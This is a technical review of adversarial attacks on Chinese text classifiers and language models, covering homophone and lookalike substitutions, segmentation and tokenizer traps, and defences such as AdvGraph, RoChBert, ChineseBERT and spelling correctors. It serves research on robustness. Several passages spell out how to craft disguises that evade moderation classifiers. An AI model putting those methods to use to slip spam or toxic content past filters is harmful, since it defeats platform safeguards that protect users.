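A segmenter would divide the review 这手机是垃圾 ("this phone is rubbish") into 这, 手机, 是 and 垃圾. An attacker can replace 垃 with 拉 ("to pull"), which is also pronounced *lā* and differs only in its left-hand component. Readers will hardly notice the change, but if the dictionary has no entry for 拉圾, the best route treats 拉 and 圾 as single characters, and the fallback may leave them separate or join them into a supposed new word.

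Whether the segmenter keeps 拉圾, a misspelling of 垃圾 ("rubbish"), as one word or splits it into two, the classifier no longer receives the word for "rubbish". A word-based classifier has no vector for 拉圾 and probably none for 圾, which rarely appears alone. The vector for 拉 reflects pulling. Both characters in 南吃, a misspelling of 难吃 ("bad-tasting"), are common words with their own vectors, but those vectors reflect "south" and "eat".

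Substituting a character can also disrupt the neighbouring word. In 东西难吃 ("the food tastes bad"), 东西 means "things". Replacing 难 with 南 creates 西南 ("southwest") across the old word boundary, so the segmenter could split the text as 东西|南|吃 or 东|西南|吃. The second split would lose 东西, even though the attacker didn't change either of its characters.

### Argot's results against word-based and character-based classifiers

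Argot's results against word-based and character-based versions of the same classifiers are the best available evidence on whether this weakness matters in practice. The table shows its untargeted attacks on product and hotel reviews. "Changed" is the average share of characters that a successful attack altered.

| Classifier | Black-box success (%) | Changed (%) | White-box success (%) | Changed (%) |
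|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based CNN | 93.73 | 14 | 99.73 | 10 |
| Word-based CNN | 98.31 | 9 | 97.88 | 13 |
| Character-based LSTM | 99.73 | 13 | 99.93 | 10 |
| Word-based LSTM | 99.05 | 9 | 98.99 | 12 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the black-box results that character-based models are generally more robust, but their figures only partly support this. Both word-based models could be fooled with fewer changes, but only the word-based CNN was fooled more often than its character-based counterpart. The character-based LSTM was fooled more often than the word-based one, by less than a percentage point.

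In the white-box attack, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues added later, character-based models were fooled slightly more often than word-based ones and with fewer changes, the reverse of the black-box result. This may be because the two attacks search differently. The black-box attack ranks the words that jieba finds, which are the units a word-based classifier reads. The white-box attack ranks single characters when it attacks a character-based model, so it can target that model more precisely. Word-based models may therefore have seemed weaker partly because the black-box attack suited them better.

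The targeted attacks on long news articles support the segmentation explanation more clearly. Averaged over the 20 combinations of original and target category, the black-box attack succeeded on 99.4 per cent of articles against the word-based CNN and changed about 5 per cent of the characters. Against the character-based CNN, it succeeded on 98.0 per cent and changed about 20 per cent. With white-box access, the attack changed about 4 per cent of the characters for the word-based model and 11 per cent for the character-based one. Relabelling education news as sports was hardest with the character-based model, where it required changing 37 per cent of the characters. With the word-based model, it required changing 10 per cent and succeeded on 96.6 per cent of articles. The researchers ran the targeted attacks only on CNNs, so it is unclear whether LSTMs would show the same gap.

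Liu, Zhang and colleagues speculate that altered characters disrupt segmentation and leave the word-based model with more words outside its vocabulary. Neither study reports how often the alterations changed jieba's segmentation. A direct test would segment the clean text, then apply the same substitutions while keeping the original word boundaries. If the word-based model did no better with the boundaries fixed, missing word vectors alone would explain its weakness.

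The edits Argot selected fit this explanation. Shuffling characters within a word played a larger part in attacks on word-based models, while lookalike characters played a larger part in attacks on character-based ones. Shuffling 难吃 into 吃难 leaves a character-based classifier with the same two tokens in reverse order, but a word-based classifier no longer receives 难吃 as a token.

Attacks on Chinese text usually target the classifier and treat the segmenter as a tool. For example, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine changes of sound, shape and meaning to fool text classifiers. Hsieh's doctoral thesis (2020), *Analysis of the robustness of recurrent and self-attentive neural networks*, covers both segmentation and adversarial inputs, but lists its adversarial examples under sentiment analysis and textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). No published attack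 appears to search for the character changes that most disrupt a Chinese segmenter, so the evidence that segmenters are a weak point is indirect.

### Classifiers that read characters

Developers had reasons unrelated to attacks to give up segmentation. Meng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?*, compared word-based and character-based neural models on language modelling, translation, sentence matching and text classification, and found that the character-based models consistently did better. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the many words that are rare in or missing from the training data, which also make word-based models more likely to memorise their training examples instead of learning general patterns.

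Chinese BERT reads one character at a time, as did the other Chinese pretrained models of that period, according to Li, Shao and colleagues. BERT learns by predicting hidden characters. Some later versions use a segmenter, only during pretraining, to hide all the characters of a word together so that the model learns to predict whole words. The finished model still receives single characters, so an attacker has no word segmentation to disrupt.

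In a model that treats each character as a token, changing 垃圾 (rubbish) to 拉圾 replaces one token and leaves the other in place. 圾 occurs almost only in 垃圾, so its embedding alone points strongly to rubbish. Changing 难吃 (bad-tasting) to 南吃 hides more of the meaning, because 吃 (eat) also appears in favourable reviews.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that Argot still fooled four character-based, BERT-type classifiers, with success rates of 78 to 81 per cent, but it had to change 32 to 39 per cent of the characters, far more than against the older networks. The lack of a segmenter cannot by itself explain this resistance, because the character-based CNN and LSTM also had none and were much easier to fool. Pretraining on large amounts of text probably explains most of it. The version of BERT pretrained to predict whole hidden words was no harder to fool than the original, at 81.2 against 81.5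 per cent, and Argot needed slightly fewer changes to fool it.

Against these models, segmentation becomes a problem for the attacker. Li, Shao and colleagues compared replacing single characters in Chinese BERT's input with replacing whole words found by jieba. Replacing characters lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points more on each of four datasets, a difference of only two to six of the 200 texts in each. But an attacker who replaces whole words relies on jieba's segmentation, and a wrong cut can produce a sentence that readers can't understand.

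### Merged characters in large language models

Large language models use subword tokenizers, which bring back a form of the segmentation problem. In training, byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters or bytes, repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, and adds each merged string to the vocabulary. It then applies these merges to new text in the order it learned them, without checking whether the result makes sense in the sentence. Unlike a word-based classifier, which can drop words, it keeps all the text, but a piece may combine characters from different words.

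Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, wrote sentences to provoke segmentation errors. They took words from the vocabularies of several models and placed them so that the correct boundary fell inside the word. One sentence begins 多吃葡萄牙会疼, "if you eat a lot of grapes, your teeth will hurt". The correct cut is 葡萄|牙 ("grapes, teeth"), but 葡萄牙 also spells "Portugal". In another, a customer raises a glass, 客户|端起, which contains 客户端 ("client software"). Models answered a question about each sentence, and an answer that contained the vocabulary word counted as wrong.

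These sentences contain no misspellings, so a spelling corrector would find nothing to fix. The effect can occur in ordinary Chinese writing, but to reproduce it in English, Wang and colleagues had to introduce a visible typing error by leaving out spaces, as in "He movestable to another place", which a tokenizer may split into "move" and "stable".

They also automated the process. From the 24,953 Chinese entries in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen-7B, a program found 1,764,692 pairs of words that create a third word across their boundary. GPT-4 wrote sentences and questions for 8,000 randomly chosen pairs. The program kept the cases in which the trap word appeared among Qwen-7B's tokens for both the sentence and the model's answer, and manual checks reduced these to 231. The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

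| Model | 44 handwritten Chinese questions | 14 handwritten English questions | 231 automatic Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 90.9 | not tested | 80.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79.5 | not tested | 40.3 |
| ERNIE-3.5 | 63.6 | not tested | 22.1 |
| GPT-4 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4 | 64.3 | 32.5 |

These rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary text, since the researchers designed the questions to mislead and chose the automatically generated ones because Qwen-7B had got them wrong. The English set also has only 14 questions. Llama-3-70B got 9 wrong when Wang and colleagues ran it themselves and 6 wrong through an online service.

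There is some evidence that the tokenizer causes the errors. Every open Chinese model failed all the handwritten questions built from its own vocabulary. Qwen1.5-72B, for example, failed all 11 questions built from Qwen's vocabulary but only 5 of the 11 built from the vocabulary of Baichuan2, another Chinese model. However, Wang and colleagues did not ask the same questions with the correct word boundaries marked, for example by a comma after 葡萄. People may also read "Portugal" at first and then go back, so a model that reads single characters might get some of the same questions wrong.

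Wang and colleagues' comparison of the two Qwen models shows that a model can answer correctly despite a wrong cut. Qwen-7B and Qwen1.5-72B share a Chinese vocabulary, yet the larger model made half as many errors on the automatic questions. In the cases that only the larger model got right, they found that both models had received the same wrong cuts, but the larger one had inferred the meaning from the rest of the sentence. Current models are well ahead of those in the study and would probably recover from more of these cuts.

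*Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) tested the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 families on thirteen tasks and found that even the strongest models struggled with typographical variation. An attacker could combine the two weaknesses by choosing a homophone that forms a new word with its neighbour, as 南 does in 东西南吃.

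## Language models that encode the sound and shape of characters

A model that reads single characters avoids segmentation errors, but its embedding table still has a separate row for each character, with no built-in link between characters that look or sound alike. If an attacker replaces 赌 in 赌博 ("gambling") with 堵 ("to block up"), the model looks up an embedding that reflects uses such as blocked traffic and drains, although the two characters sound the same and differ only on the left. Several research groups have tried to build similarity of sound and shape into the model, so that a change that looks small to a reader also changes the model's representation only slightly.

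If 赌 has the embedding (4, 1) and 堵 has (1, 5), the distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Suppose each character also has a second vector describing its sound and shape, which is (2, 2) for both. Averaging each character's two vectors gives (3, 1.5) for 赌 and (1.5, 3.5) for 堵, which are only 2.5 apart. Joining them end to end gives (4, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 5, 2, 2), which are still 5 apart. Half of the joined values stay the same when one character replaces the other, but this helps only if the model has learned to rely on that half when the other half doesn't fit the sentence.

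Representing similar characters alike can also obscure differences in meaning. 喝 (*hē*, "to drink") and 渴 (*kě*, "thirsty") differ only in their left-hand component, but 我喝了 means "I've had a drink" and 我渴了 means "I'm thirsty". Nearly every character has many similar ones. In *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2019) counted an average of 297 sound or shape variants per character in their data, and 2,332 for the character with the most. A model that treated all of these as one character would lose much of its vocabulary, so most designs keep the ordinary embedding and add to it.

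### Graphs of similar characters

StoneSkipping, Jiang and colleagues' spam detection model, starts from a graph that links similar characters. It bases the links on three codes: pinyin with tone, the character's strokes in writing order, and Zhengma, a keyboard code based on components. The program compares Zhengma codes using the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements two codes share divided by the number of distinct elements across the two. The code for 课 ("course") is SKF. Counted letter by letter, SKF and another character's code, WTKF, share two of five distinct letters, so their index is 2/5 = 0.4.

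The program then takes random walks along the links and learns a vector for each character that it can use to predict the others on the walk. Characters that share neighbours can therefore have similar vectors even if they aren't directly linked. StoneSkipping also groups characters that tend to appear together on these walks into "variation families" and adds family information to each character's vector. This should reduce the influence of rare resemblances that spammers don't use.

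A gate combines the graph vector G with an ordinary vector T, which reflects the contexts in which the character occurs:

N = P ⊙ T + (1 − P) ⊙ G

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position. A trained layer uses T and G to calculate P, which contains weights between 0 and 1. If the weight at one position is 0.3, T is 2.0 and G is 1.0, the result is 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.3. The model can therefore rely more on sound and shape for some characters than for others. Layers that read the text in both directions then process the combined vectors.

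Jiang and colleagues tested the model on about 49,000 text messages and 37,000 product reviews, roughly half of them spam. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Text messages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Context vectors (Skip-gram) | 80.7 | 69.3 |
| Spelling correction | 78.2 | 68.8 |
| Graph vectors (node2vec) | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| StoneSkipping | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The training sets contained real spam of the same kind as the test sets, so the classifier could learn some disguised spellings directly. The test sets were also fixed, so the results show how well StoneSkipping handles disguises that spammers had already used, but not how well it would handle someone probing the finished system.

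In *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation*, Li, Du and colleagues (2021) ran both kinds of test on a simpler design, AdvGraph. Its graph covers 3,000 common characters. It links two characters by sound if their pinyin is the same or if deleting one letter turns one spelling into the other, as with *zhong* and *zong*. It also links each character to the ten that look most like it, based on vectors that a neural network produces from 24 × 24 images of the characters.

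People prepared 10,000 training examples for this network, each with a character x, a similar character x⁺ and a dissimilar one x⁻. Training minimises the sum of this loss over all examples:

L = max(0, ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖² − ‖h(x) − h(x⁻)‖² + α)

Suppose x is 赌, x⁺ is 堵, x⁻ is 国 and α is 0.5. If the squared distance from 赌 is 0.2 to 堵 and 0.9 to 国, the loss is max(0, 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.5) = 0, so this example requires no further change. If the squared distance to 国 is instead 0.4, the loss is 0.3, and training pulls 赌 and 堵 together and pushes 国 away from 赌.

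Random walks again turn the graph into vectors. Li and colleagues give the example of 微, the first character of 微信 ("WeChat"), which advertisers sometimes replace with 崴. The graph has no direct link between the two, but the walks can connect them through other characters. The classifier processes the ordinary vectors and the graph vectors separately, then joins the outputs before choosing a label.

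For the test on human disguises, the researchers collected 1,000 respelled spam advertisements and 1,000 respelled negative film comments. The table compares percentage accuracy on these with that on ordinary test sets. The BiLSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions.

| Classifier | Ordinary spam test | Respelled advertisements | Ordinary film comments | Respelled film comments |
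|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 92.8 | 63.0 | 87.4 | 66.9 |
| CNN with spelling corrector | 92.0 | 75.8 | 86.4 | 73.4 |
| CNN with AdvGraph | 92.8 | 91.6 | 87.2 | 85.7 |
| BiLSTM | 89.3 | 61.8 | 85.1 | 62.2 |
| BiLSTM with spelling corrector | 88.6 | 74.3 | 84.5 | 71.5 |
| BiLSTM with AdvGraph | 91.4 | 89.8 | 86.4 | 83.9 |

AdvGraph recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. But every respelled text in this test is either spam or negative, so a classifier that treated odd spellings as a sign of spam would also do well. The test does not measure how often the graph makes the classifier flag harmless posts with typing errors.

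In the adaptive test, the attack queried the complete defended system and could make up to four changes in texts of about 40 characters. It fooled the undefended BiLSTM on about 76 per cent of texts in both tasks. The spelling corrector lowered this only to 72 to 74 per cent, while AdvGraph lowered it to 39 to 40 per cent. AdvGraph therefore protects against an attacker who can query the system, but much less than the results on collected texts suggest.

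### Attaching a graph to a pretrained model

AdvGraph's classifiers learned their ordinary vectors from scratch. *RoChBert* adapts the idea to pretrained BERT models. Its graph covers more than twice as many characters as AdvGraph's and has an average of 28 links per character.

RoChBert adds the graph after BERT's last layer, so BERT's input stays the same. BERT outputs one vector per position. In parallel, a small network condenses the graph vectors of the same characters into a single vector for the whole text. RoChBert attaches a copy of this vector to each of BERT's outputs, and a further layer mixes the two before classification. The graph vectors stay fixed during fine-tuning, so training on a particular task cannot overwrite the information about sound and shape.

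RoChBert also trains on attacked text. Ordinary adversarial training adds the attacked texts that fooled the model to the training data, with their correct labels. RoChBert also adds the intermediate versions from each successful attack. If changing 难 to 南 in a review only lowers the classifier's confidence, and a second change changes its prediction, both versions go into the training data. Because each attacked text provides several examples, attacking only 17 per cent of the training texts in one dataset of product and hotel reviews produced as many new examples as there were originals.

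The paper's claim that RoChBert does not sacrifice accuracy on clean text holds for its tests on reviews and news, but not for its test on whether one sentence follows from another. In that test, training on texts from the two attacks that search for effective changes lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the BERT version. With randomly chosen changes, accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of the original. Exact wording matters more in this task, so blurred differences between characters may explain part of the loss.

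In *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration*, Xiong, Qing and colleagues (2024) present CHANGE, a method that passes information from the graph to the model as extra text. In one of their examples, 您有筷递超时未取 ("you have an overdue parcel"), the sender has replaced the 快 in 快递 ("courier delivery") with 筷 ("chopsticks"), which is also pronounced *kuài*.

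CHANGE uses a language model to estimate how probable each character is in its context, and marks the least probable ones as suspicious. If it marks 筷, it looks up the character in a graph of sound-alikes, lookalikes and pinyin spellings, and adds candidates such as 快 to the end of the sentence, with markers that indicate the kind of resemblance. A mask allows each candidate to exchange information only with the suspicious character, so poor suggestions don't disturb the rest of the sentence. Because 筷 stays in place, a wrong suggestion doesn't erase it the way a wrong correction would.

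Fine-tuning alone does not teach a model to use these candidates well. Xiong and colleagues therefore add a pretraining stage in which a program alters sentences using the graph. The model learns to identify the changed characters, predict a hidden marker and predict a hidden character. This stage took about ten hours on 12 GB of text.

### Font images and pinyin strings as input

*ChineseBERT* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds sound and shape into the model's input from the start of pretraining. For each character, the model combines an ordinary embedding, a glyph vector and a pinyin vector, all of equal length.

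The glyph vector comes from 24 × 24 grayscale pictures of the character in three fonts, FangSong, XingKai and LiShu. The model flattens the pictures into a single list of brightness values and multiplies it by a learned weight matrix to produce the vector. Three such pictures contain 1,728 values, although the paper gives 2,352, which would fit 28 × 28 pictures. 赌 and 堵 share their right-hand side, so many of their values are nearly equal and their glyph vectors start out similar.

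A program writes each character's pronunciation in eight slots, and a small convolutional network turns these into the pinyin vector. The network examines two neighbouring slots at a time and keeps the highest value from each filter. Both 堵 and 赌 become *d*, *u*, a symbol for the third tone and five fillers, so their pinyin vectors are identical. The program uses context to choose between readings, such as *háng* and *xíng* for 行, so changing one character could also change the pinyin of a neighbouring character.

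ChineseBERT joins a character's ordinary embedding to its sound and shape vectors, and a trained layer reduces the result to the length of one embedding. This step does not require the model to give sound and shape more weight when the ordinary embedding is misleading. The model is pretrained to predict hidden characters in ordinary web text, where disguised words are rare.

Sun and colleagues designed ChineseBERT to understand ordinary text better, and the gains were mostly small. On one reading comprehension test, it gave exact answers to 75.35 per cent of questions, compared with 75.20 per cent for a RoBERTa model of the same size. On another test, ChineseBERT scored 66.2 per cent and RoBERTa 63.8 per cent. Because they changed the input layer, they could not start from an existing BERT and had to pretrain their model from scratch.

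### Spelling out characters before tokenization

Si and colleagues encode pronunciation in the tokens. Their program writes each character as its pinyin, its tone and a separator, and a subword tokenizer then splits the resulting string. Frequent strings become single tokens, so a text often takes fewer tokens than it would with one token per character, up to 40 per cent fewer on one dataset of long texts.

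The standard version adds a number that distinguishes characters with the same pronunciation, so 难 and 南 remain different. A variant omits this number, so both characters become *nan* with the second tone, and 难吃 and 南吃 produce the same tokens. The classifier therefore cannot give them different labels, however it is trained. The variant also removes the effect of replacing a simplified character with its traditional form, since both are pronounced the same.

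This protection comes from discarding information. 他 ("he"), 她 ("she") and 它 ("it") are all pronounced *tā*, and without the number, the model must infer from context which one the writer meant. The model is still vulnerable to near homophones and to lookalikes with a different pronunciation.

Spelling out the characters did not reduce accuracy on clean text. Over ten tasks, the standard pinyin version averaged 71.42 per cent and a version based on Wubi, which encodes components, averaged 71.36, compared with 70.75 for a character tokenizer. The pinyin version still led by about 0.6 points when Si and colleagues used a larger model and more pretraining text. These gains are only about two to three times the variation between runs, but they indicate that a model can learn to process Chinese from phonetic spellings.

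### Pretraining on synthetic attacks

*RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) combines vectors for meaning, sound and shape with pretraining on altered sentences. It uses contrastive learning, which here trains the model to produce similar outputs for a sentence and its altered version, and different outputs for unrelated sentences. The altered version contains a synthetic attack, such as a typing error or a synonym.

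A contrastive loss commonly has this form:

L = −log( e^(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ_j e^(s(h, h_j)/τ) )

The vector h represents the original sentence and h⁺ its altered version. The sum covers h⁺ and the vectors of unrelated sentences, s measures similarity, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 0.5, the similarity between 这糖很难吃 ("this candy tastes bad") and 这糖很南吃 is 0.8, and two unrelated sentences have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 to the original. The altered version's share of the sum is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.82 + 1.22) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.48. If its similarity were 0.4, its share would be 0.42 and the loss 0.86. Training to reduce this loss makes the model's output for the whole sentence depend less on whether the writer used 难 or 南.

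Su and colleagues report that RoCBert outperformed strong comparison models on five Chinese language tasks under three black-box attacks, without losing accuracy on clean text. It was also the best at detecting toxic posts that people had disguised by hand. Su and colleagues found that all three kinds of vector contributed to robustness. RoChBert's developers object that robustness acquired in pretraining may be lost when a model is fine-tuned for a specific task.

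### Features or training on attacked text

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Argot, tested sound and shape features in a character-based CNN without any training on attacked text. Adding pinyin vectors lowered Argot's success rate only from 70.1 to 65.4 per cent, and adding glyph vectors lowered it from 80.1 to 77.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues later explain that the pinyin figures are for attacks that use only sound-alikes and the glyph figures for attacks that use only lookalikes. Each feature therefore prevented few successful attacks, even of the kind it should handle best.

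The pinyin vectors in this test hardly change when an attacker swaps homophones. The likely problem is that the classifier was trained on clean reviews, where the ordinary vectors are reliable, so it did not learn to rely on pronunciation.

Tests on ChineseBERT also suggest that sound and shape features do little on their own. Liu and colleagues found that the Argot attack succeeded on 77.0 per cent of texts against ChineseBERT, compared with 81.5 per cent against the original Chinese BERT and 78.1 per cent against a RoBERTa version. Argot had to change 39 per cent of the characters for both ChineseBERT and RoBERTa. *RoChBert* compares ChineseBERT with other models under an attack that uses TEXTBUGGER's word ranking and substitutes characters similar in sound or shape. The table gives the attack's success rate with no limit on the number of characters changed and, after the slash, with a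 limit of 20 per cent.

| Model | Product and hotel reviews | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.5 / 69.3 | 78.8 / 60.2 | 58.4 / 43.2 |
| ChineseBERT | 93.3 / 42.7 | 92.2 / 59.4 | 69.8 / 36.2 |
| BERT with RoChBert | 64.5 / 34.9 | 36.4 / 29.2 | 9.7 / 9.1 |

ChineseBERT was more robust than BERT when the attack had a limit, but without one it was easier to fool on film reviews and news. Comparing it with a single BERT version is also unreliable. On film reviews, the unlimited attack succeeded on 79 to almost 100 per cent of texts across the four BERT versions tested, none of which had sound or shape features. This range of about 21 points is wider than the gap between ChineseBERT and BERT under the unlimited attack on any of the three datasets. RoChBert, which trains on attacked text, gains more over the same BERT than ChineseBERT does.

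An ablation removes or adds parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. RoChBert's ablation used BERT on film reviews, with the same attack.

| Version | Success, no limit (%) | Success, at most 20% changed (%) | Characters changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.8 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Graph only | 71.5 | 50.3 | 16.4 |
| Attacked training text only | 68.0 | 48.0 | 17.6 |
| Both, simply joined | 73.2 | 19.4 | 40.7 |
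| Full RoChBert | 36.4 | 29.2 | 12.4 |

The graph and the training each reduced the attack's success rate by 7 to 12 percentage points. Together they reduced it far more, but the size of the reduction depended on how RoChBert combined them and how robustness was measured. Simply joining the vectors did little against an attack that could change any number of characters, but the attack then had to change 41 per cent of them, leaving a text that few readers would follow. When the attack could change at most 20 per cent of the characters, this simple version was more robust than the full RoChBert.

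This pattern fits the idea that features become useful once training rewards the model for using them. But the full RoChBert has additional layers, and the researchers did not test these without attacked training text or with a meaningless graph, such as one with random links. Part of the gain could therefore come from the larger model learning more from attacked text, whatever the graph contains.

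CHANGE provides a second way to separate the two. Xiong and colleagues report F1 scores with the graph candidates alone and with the additional pretraining, using a Chinese BERT that learned to predict whole hidden words.

| Test | BERT | With graph candidates | With candidates and pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, clean | 54.0 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| News headlines, altered by Argot | 49.6 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
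| Matching questions, altered by Argot | 59.4 | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| Real messages, half of them from fraudsters and similar senders | 82.8 | 84.1 | 85.9 |

In each of the last three rows, the graph candidates account for about 1.3 or 1.4 points and the pretraining on altered sentences for about 1.9. These gains are modest, and the set of real messages is small. Xiong and colleagues tested on a tenth of its roughly 4,000 texts, so an improvement of 1.3 points corresponds to only a few messages.

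Xiong and colleagues also independently tested RoCBert. When they altered headlines using their graph, RoCBert lost 1.3 points and the ordinary BERT lost 3.4. When they used Argot instead, both lost 4.4. On question matching, Argot's changes lowered RoCBert's score by 8.3 points and BERT's by 9.5. RoCBert's advantage was therefore larger on simple substitutions than on Argot's wider range of changes.

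These losses are far smaller than Argot's success rates of 78 to 81 per cent against similar models in Liu and colleagues' study. Xiong and colleagues may have altered the test texts once and given the same texts to every model. The attack in their other test also chose its substitutes from the graph used to train CHANGE, which favours CHANGE.

AdvGraph fits this pattern less easily because it almost halved the success rate of an adaptive attack without adding attacked texts to the training data. Its spam detector may have learned disguised spellings anyway, because it was trained on real Taobao shopping comments. But AdvGraph also worked on film reviews, where disguises are probably less common. The attack's limit of four changes per text may explain part of the result. When RoChBert's developers joined a similar graph to BERT in the same simple way, the attack's success rate on film reviews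 fell by only 7 points without a limit and by 10 points with one. A graph may therefore help more when a classifier learns its vectors from scratch than when it builds on a pretrained model.

Liu and colleagues did not test adversarial training because they considered it resource-intensive and of limited use against unfamiliar attacks. *RoChBert* offers some evidence against the second objection. BERT was trained on texts from the TEXTBUGGER-style attack, then tested against PWWS, an English attack that ranks words differently. When PWWS could change at most 20 per cent of the characters, the training cut its success rate from 68 to 28 per cent on product and hotel reviews, from 61 to 27 per cent on film reviews and from 26 to 7 per cent on news. Without that limit, its success rate on news was still 81 per cent after training.

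Only PWWS's search method was new to the model, since both attacks used sound-alikes and lookalikes as substitutes. The RoChBert paper leaves out character splitting and symbol insertion, arguing that rules can easily filter them. But rules that rejoin components also damage unaltered text, so splitting is harder to filter than the paper suggests. RoChBert's graph has no entries for Latin letters or digits, so a word written in pinyin has no graph vector. An attacker who knows this could avoid characters that the graph covers.

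In the tests of AdvGraph, RoChBert and ChineseBERT, the attack ran against the model under test and could adapt to it, but the attacker saw only the model's outputs. An attacker with access to the parameters could look for substitutes whose graph, glyph or pinyin vectors differ most from the original's, and would probably succeed more often.

### Use beside large language models

Xiong and colleagues compared RoCBert with CHANGE to a March 2023 version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, using the same news headlines. RoCBert's F1 score fell from 56.9 on clean headlines to 54.3 on those altered by Argot, while ChatGPT's fell more than twice as far, from 43.7 to 37.5. But RoCBert had trained on about 50,000 labelled headlines, which probably explains why it also did much better on the clean ones. ChatGPT has changed a lot since then, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

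These designs are hard to transfer to large language models. ChineseBERT and RoCBert need a pinyin and a picture for each token, which is straightforward when each token is one character, but a large language model's subword tokens may contain several characters or part of one. Adding new input vectors would also require further pretraining, which only the model's developer could afford. Users of a commercial model can change only its input text, for example by including the pinyin, which improved GPT-4o's results on disguised RedNote posts. CHANGE's suggestions are also text, so users could try adding them to a prompt.

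A small classifier is still attractive to a platform that must check every post, since running a large language model on each one costs much more. The papers on all four graph methods have co-authors at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the tests used comments from its shopping site and messages from a real application. The company evidently had a practical interest in these methods until at least 2024, but the papers do not establish that its moderation systems use them.

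## Correcting the text before it is classified

A platform can run a program that corrects altered text before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier itself. Researchers call this input purification. If the program turns 这糖很南吃 back into 这糖很难吃 ("this candy tastes bad"), any classifier that gets the original review right will also get the altered one right. The closest existing tools are Chinese spelling correctors, built to fix accidental typing errors.

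### How Chinese spelling correction works

Chinese spelling correction is the task of finding wrong characters in a text and restoring the intended ones. The survey *Chinese Spelling Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the input as a sentence of *n* characters, x₁ to xₙ, and the output as a sentence of the same length, y₁ to yₙ. The corrector may replace characters but not add or delete any. This suits errors from pinyin keyboards, speech recognition and text scanners, which usually produce the right number of characters but get a few wrong. In a 2010 count that the survey cites, 83 per cent of errors involved similar pronunciation and 48 per cent similar shape, so at least 31 per cent involved both.

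Many correctors use a confusion set, which lists the characters that people often mistake for each character. The list for 無 ("without"), for example, might contain 吾, 嫵 and 舞. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) describes a set with 216,483 pairs for 5,303 characters, or about 41 per character. Choosing from 41 candidates is much easier than choosing from thousands, but a corrector restricted to the set can never restore a character outside it. *An Error-Guided Correction Model for Chinese Spelling Error Correction* (2023) discusses this limit, and *Domain-shift Conditioning using Adaptable Filtering via Hierarchical Embeddings* (2020) reports that coverage falls to 73 per cent when the kind of text changes. A spammer who has the list can also choose substitutes that are not on it.

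Confusion sets also supply training data. *Improving Chinese Spelling Check by Character Pronunciation Prediction* (2022) describes a corrector called SCOPE. Its developers treated a million Chinese Wikipedia articles as correct text and selected 15 per cent of the characters at random. They replaced 80 per cent of the selected characters with easily confused ones and 10 per cent with random ones, and left the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. The model learns to reproduce the original text.

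Other systems use a detector to estimate the probability that each character is wrong, and a corrector to choose replacements only where that probability is high. Early versions hid each flagged character completely before predicting a replacement. In 这糖很南吃, hiding 南 leaves "this candy is very ＿ to eat", and 好 ("good") fits the gap at least as well as the intended 难 ("hard"), so the corrector could turn a complaint into praise.

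Soft-Masked BERT (2020) keeps part of the flagged character. If the detector's probability is *p*, the corrector receives this blend at that position:

e′ = p × e_mask + (1 − p) × e

Here e is the character's embedding and e_mask is the embedding that stands for a hidden character. With *p* = 0.9, a tenth of the embedding of 南 remains. This partial masking can still weaken the clue that the character provides, so a later system, MDCSpell, also gives the corrector the original sentence.

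### Disguises that change the length

A corrector that must return text of the same length as its input cannot undo three of the six edits that people make by hand. The word 赌博 ("gambling") has two characters, but 贝者博 and 赌&博 have three, and *du bo* has four letters and a space. Given 贝者博, the corrector has to return three characters, so it cannot return 赌博. It also has no single wrong character to find, since 贝, 者 and 博 are all correctly written. Initials keep the length (*yh* for 银行, "bank"), but the corrector still has to match Latin letters to Chinese characters.

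In *Learning from Mistakes*, Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested correctors on 1,000 sentences for each kind of disguise. PLOME, a BERT-type corrector trained with a confusion set, had an F1 score of 59.7 on the full-pinyin test and 3.2 on split characters. Plain BERT scored 54.4 on split characters, so a corrector of this type can partly succeed even when the disguised and original texts differ in length. A developer can, for instance, pad the shorter text and let the corrector output blanks. A model that writes a new sentence one character at a time, and stops when the sentence is complete, does not need this workaround.

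### TextShield

TextShield, which Li and colleagues published in 2020 together with the six edits, uses a translation model to rewrite disguised Chinese as ordinary Chinese. A classifier with three kinds of embedding then labels the result.

The translation model has an encoder, which reads the disguised text, and a decoder, which writes the corrected one. Both are LSTMs with two layers. In the paper's example, the input 洁身自好远离堵搏 advises the reader to behave well and keep away from gambling, but lookalikes have replaced both characters of 赌博. For each output position *i*, the decoder computes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors:

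c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, where α_ij = e^(e_ij) / Σ_k e^(e_ik)

The vector h_j represents the input around position *j*, and e_ij is a learned score for how much that position matters to the output. When the decoder writes 赌, most of the weight should fall on 堵. Most characters need no change, so a shortcut connection helps the model copy its input.

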